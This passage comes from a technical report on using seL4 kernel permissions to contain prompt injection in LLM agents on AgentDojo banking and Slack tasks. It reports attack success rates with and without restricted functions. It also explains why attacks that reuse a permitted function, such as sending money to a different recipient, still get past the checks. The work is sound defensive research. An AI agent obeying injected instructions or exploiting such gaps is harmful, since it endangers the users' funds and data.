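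A parser is not enough if the agents need the text itself, for example to summarize a customer's complaint. In that case, Alhindi suggests cutting some of the links between agents, or removing access to private data or the power to act from any agent the text can reach. Running the check again shows whether the change worked.

### AgentDojo with only the necessary functions

Alhindi also measured how much limited permissions reduce prompt injection on AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini attempted 249 combinations of a task and an attack, and 37 tasks without an attack, three times each.

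The agent's domain could call every function in one configuration and only the functions needed for the user's task in the other. The model saw the full list of functions in both, so only the permissions differed.

| | Every function | Necessary functions only |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 48% | 7% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 68% | 58% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |

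During the attacks, the restricted agent tried 2,095 calls to functions it had no access to, and the kernel refused them all. The drop in completed tasks was not statistically significant, but 37 tasks are too few to rule out a real loss. Some tasks may fail because the model tries an unnecessary function and the kernel refuses the call.

The kernel accounts for only part of the reduction in successful attacks. Of the 358 attacks that succeeded against the unrestricted agent, the kernel stopped 233 by refusing a function they needed. Another 90 failed without such a refusal, for instance because the model did not follow the injected instruction in that run.

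A fooled model may still fail to carry out an attack, so Alhindi also replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker needed. The script succeeded in 248 of the 249 cases when every function was available. With the restricted permissions, the kernel stopped 181 of those 248 attacks, or 73%.

The other 67 attacks used only functions that the user's task required. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the agent's domain must be able to call `send_money`. An attacker who controls the agent can call the same function with a different recipient, because the channel's permission does not depend on the recipient. The script's 27% success rate is a better measure of what function permissions fail to block than the model's 7%, because it does not depend on the model's mistakes.

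Alhindi proposes adding checks on arguments or data flow in a trusted domain that no agent can bypass. The payment monitor would be one such check.

### From the prototype to a verified system

The seL4 proofs do not cover Alhindi's prototype, which uses a debugging build of the kernel with time budgets, on a 64-bit Arm computer simulated in QEMU. Verification of the code that sets up the domains is still in progress. A deployment would need a verified configuration on real hardware and might have to give up the time budgets, since the table above lists no integrity proof for any kernel that has them.

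Some of the prototype also runs outside seL4. The relay holds every conversation and the password for the model service, and QEMU controls which network addresses the agents can reach. In the AgentDojo tests, the benchmark's tools ran on the host computer. The kernel decided whether the agent could request a function, and the host then carried out the request.

The attack results come from one model and two of AgentDojo's four settings. Alhindi took the permissions from the benchmark's reference solutions, which list the functions each task needs. A designer who chose permissions before seeing the task would probably grant more of them, and more attacks could succeed. The accounts experiment tested one team with one malicious email.

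The team check also requires the team's members and links to be fixed before the system starts. seL4 can create domains and grant or revoke capabilities while it runs, but the report produced at build time would then no longer describe everything the agents can do. Another obstacle is that most existing agent software cannot run directly in an seL4 domain. Alhindi wrote the agents' loops in MicroPython, a small version of Python. Running existing software in a Linux virtual machine on seL4 would be easier but would lose some of the guarantees.
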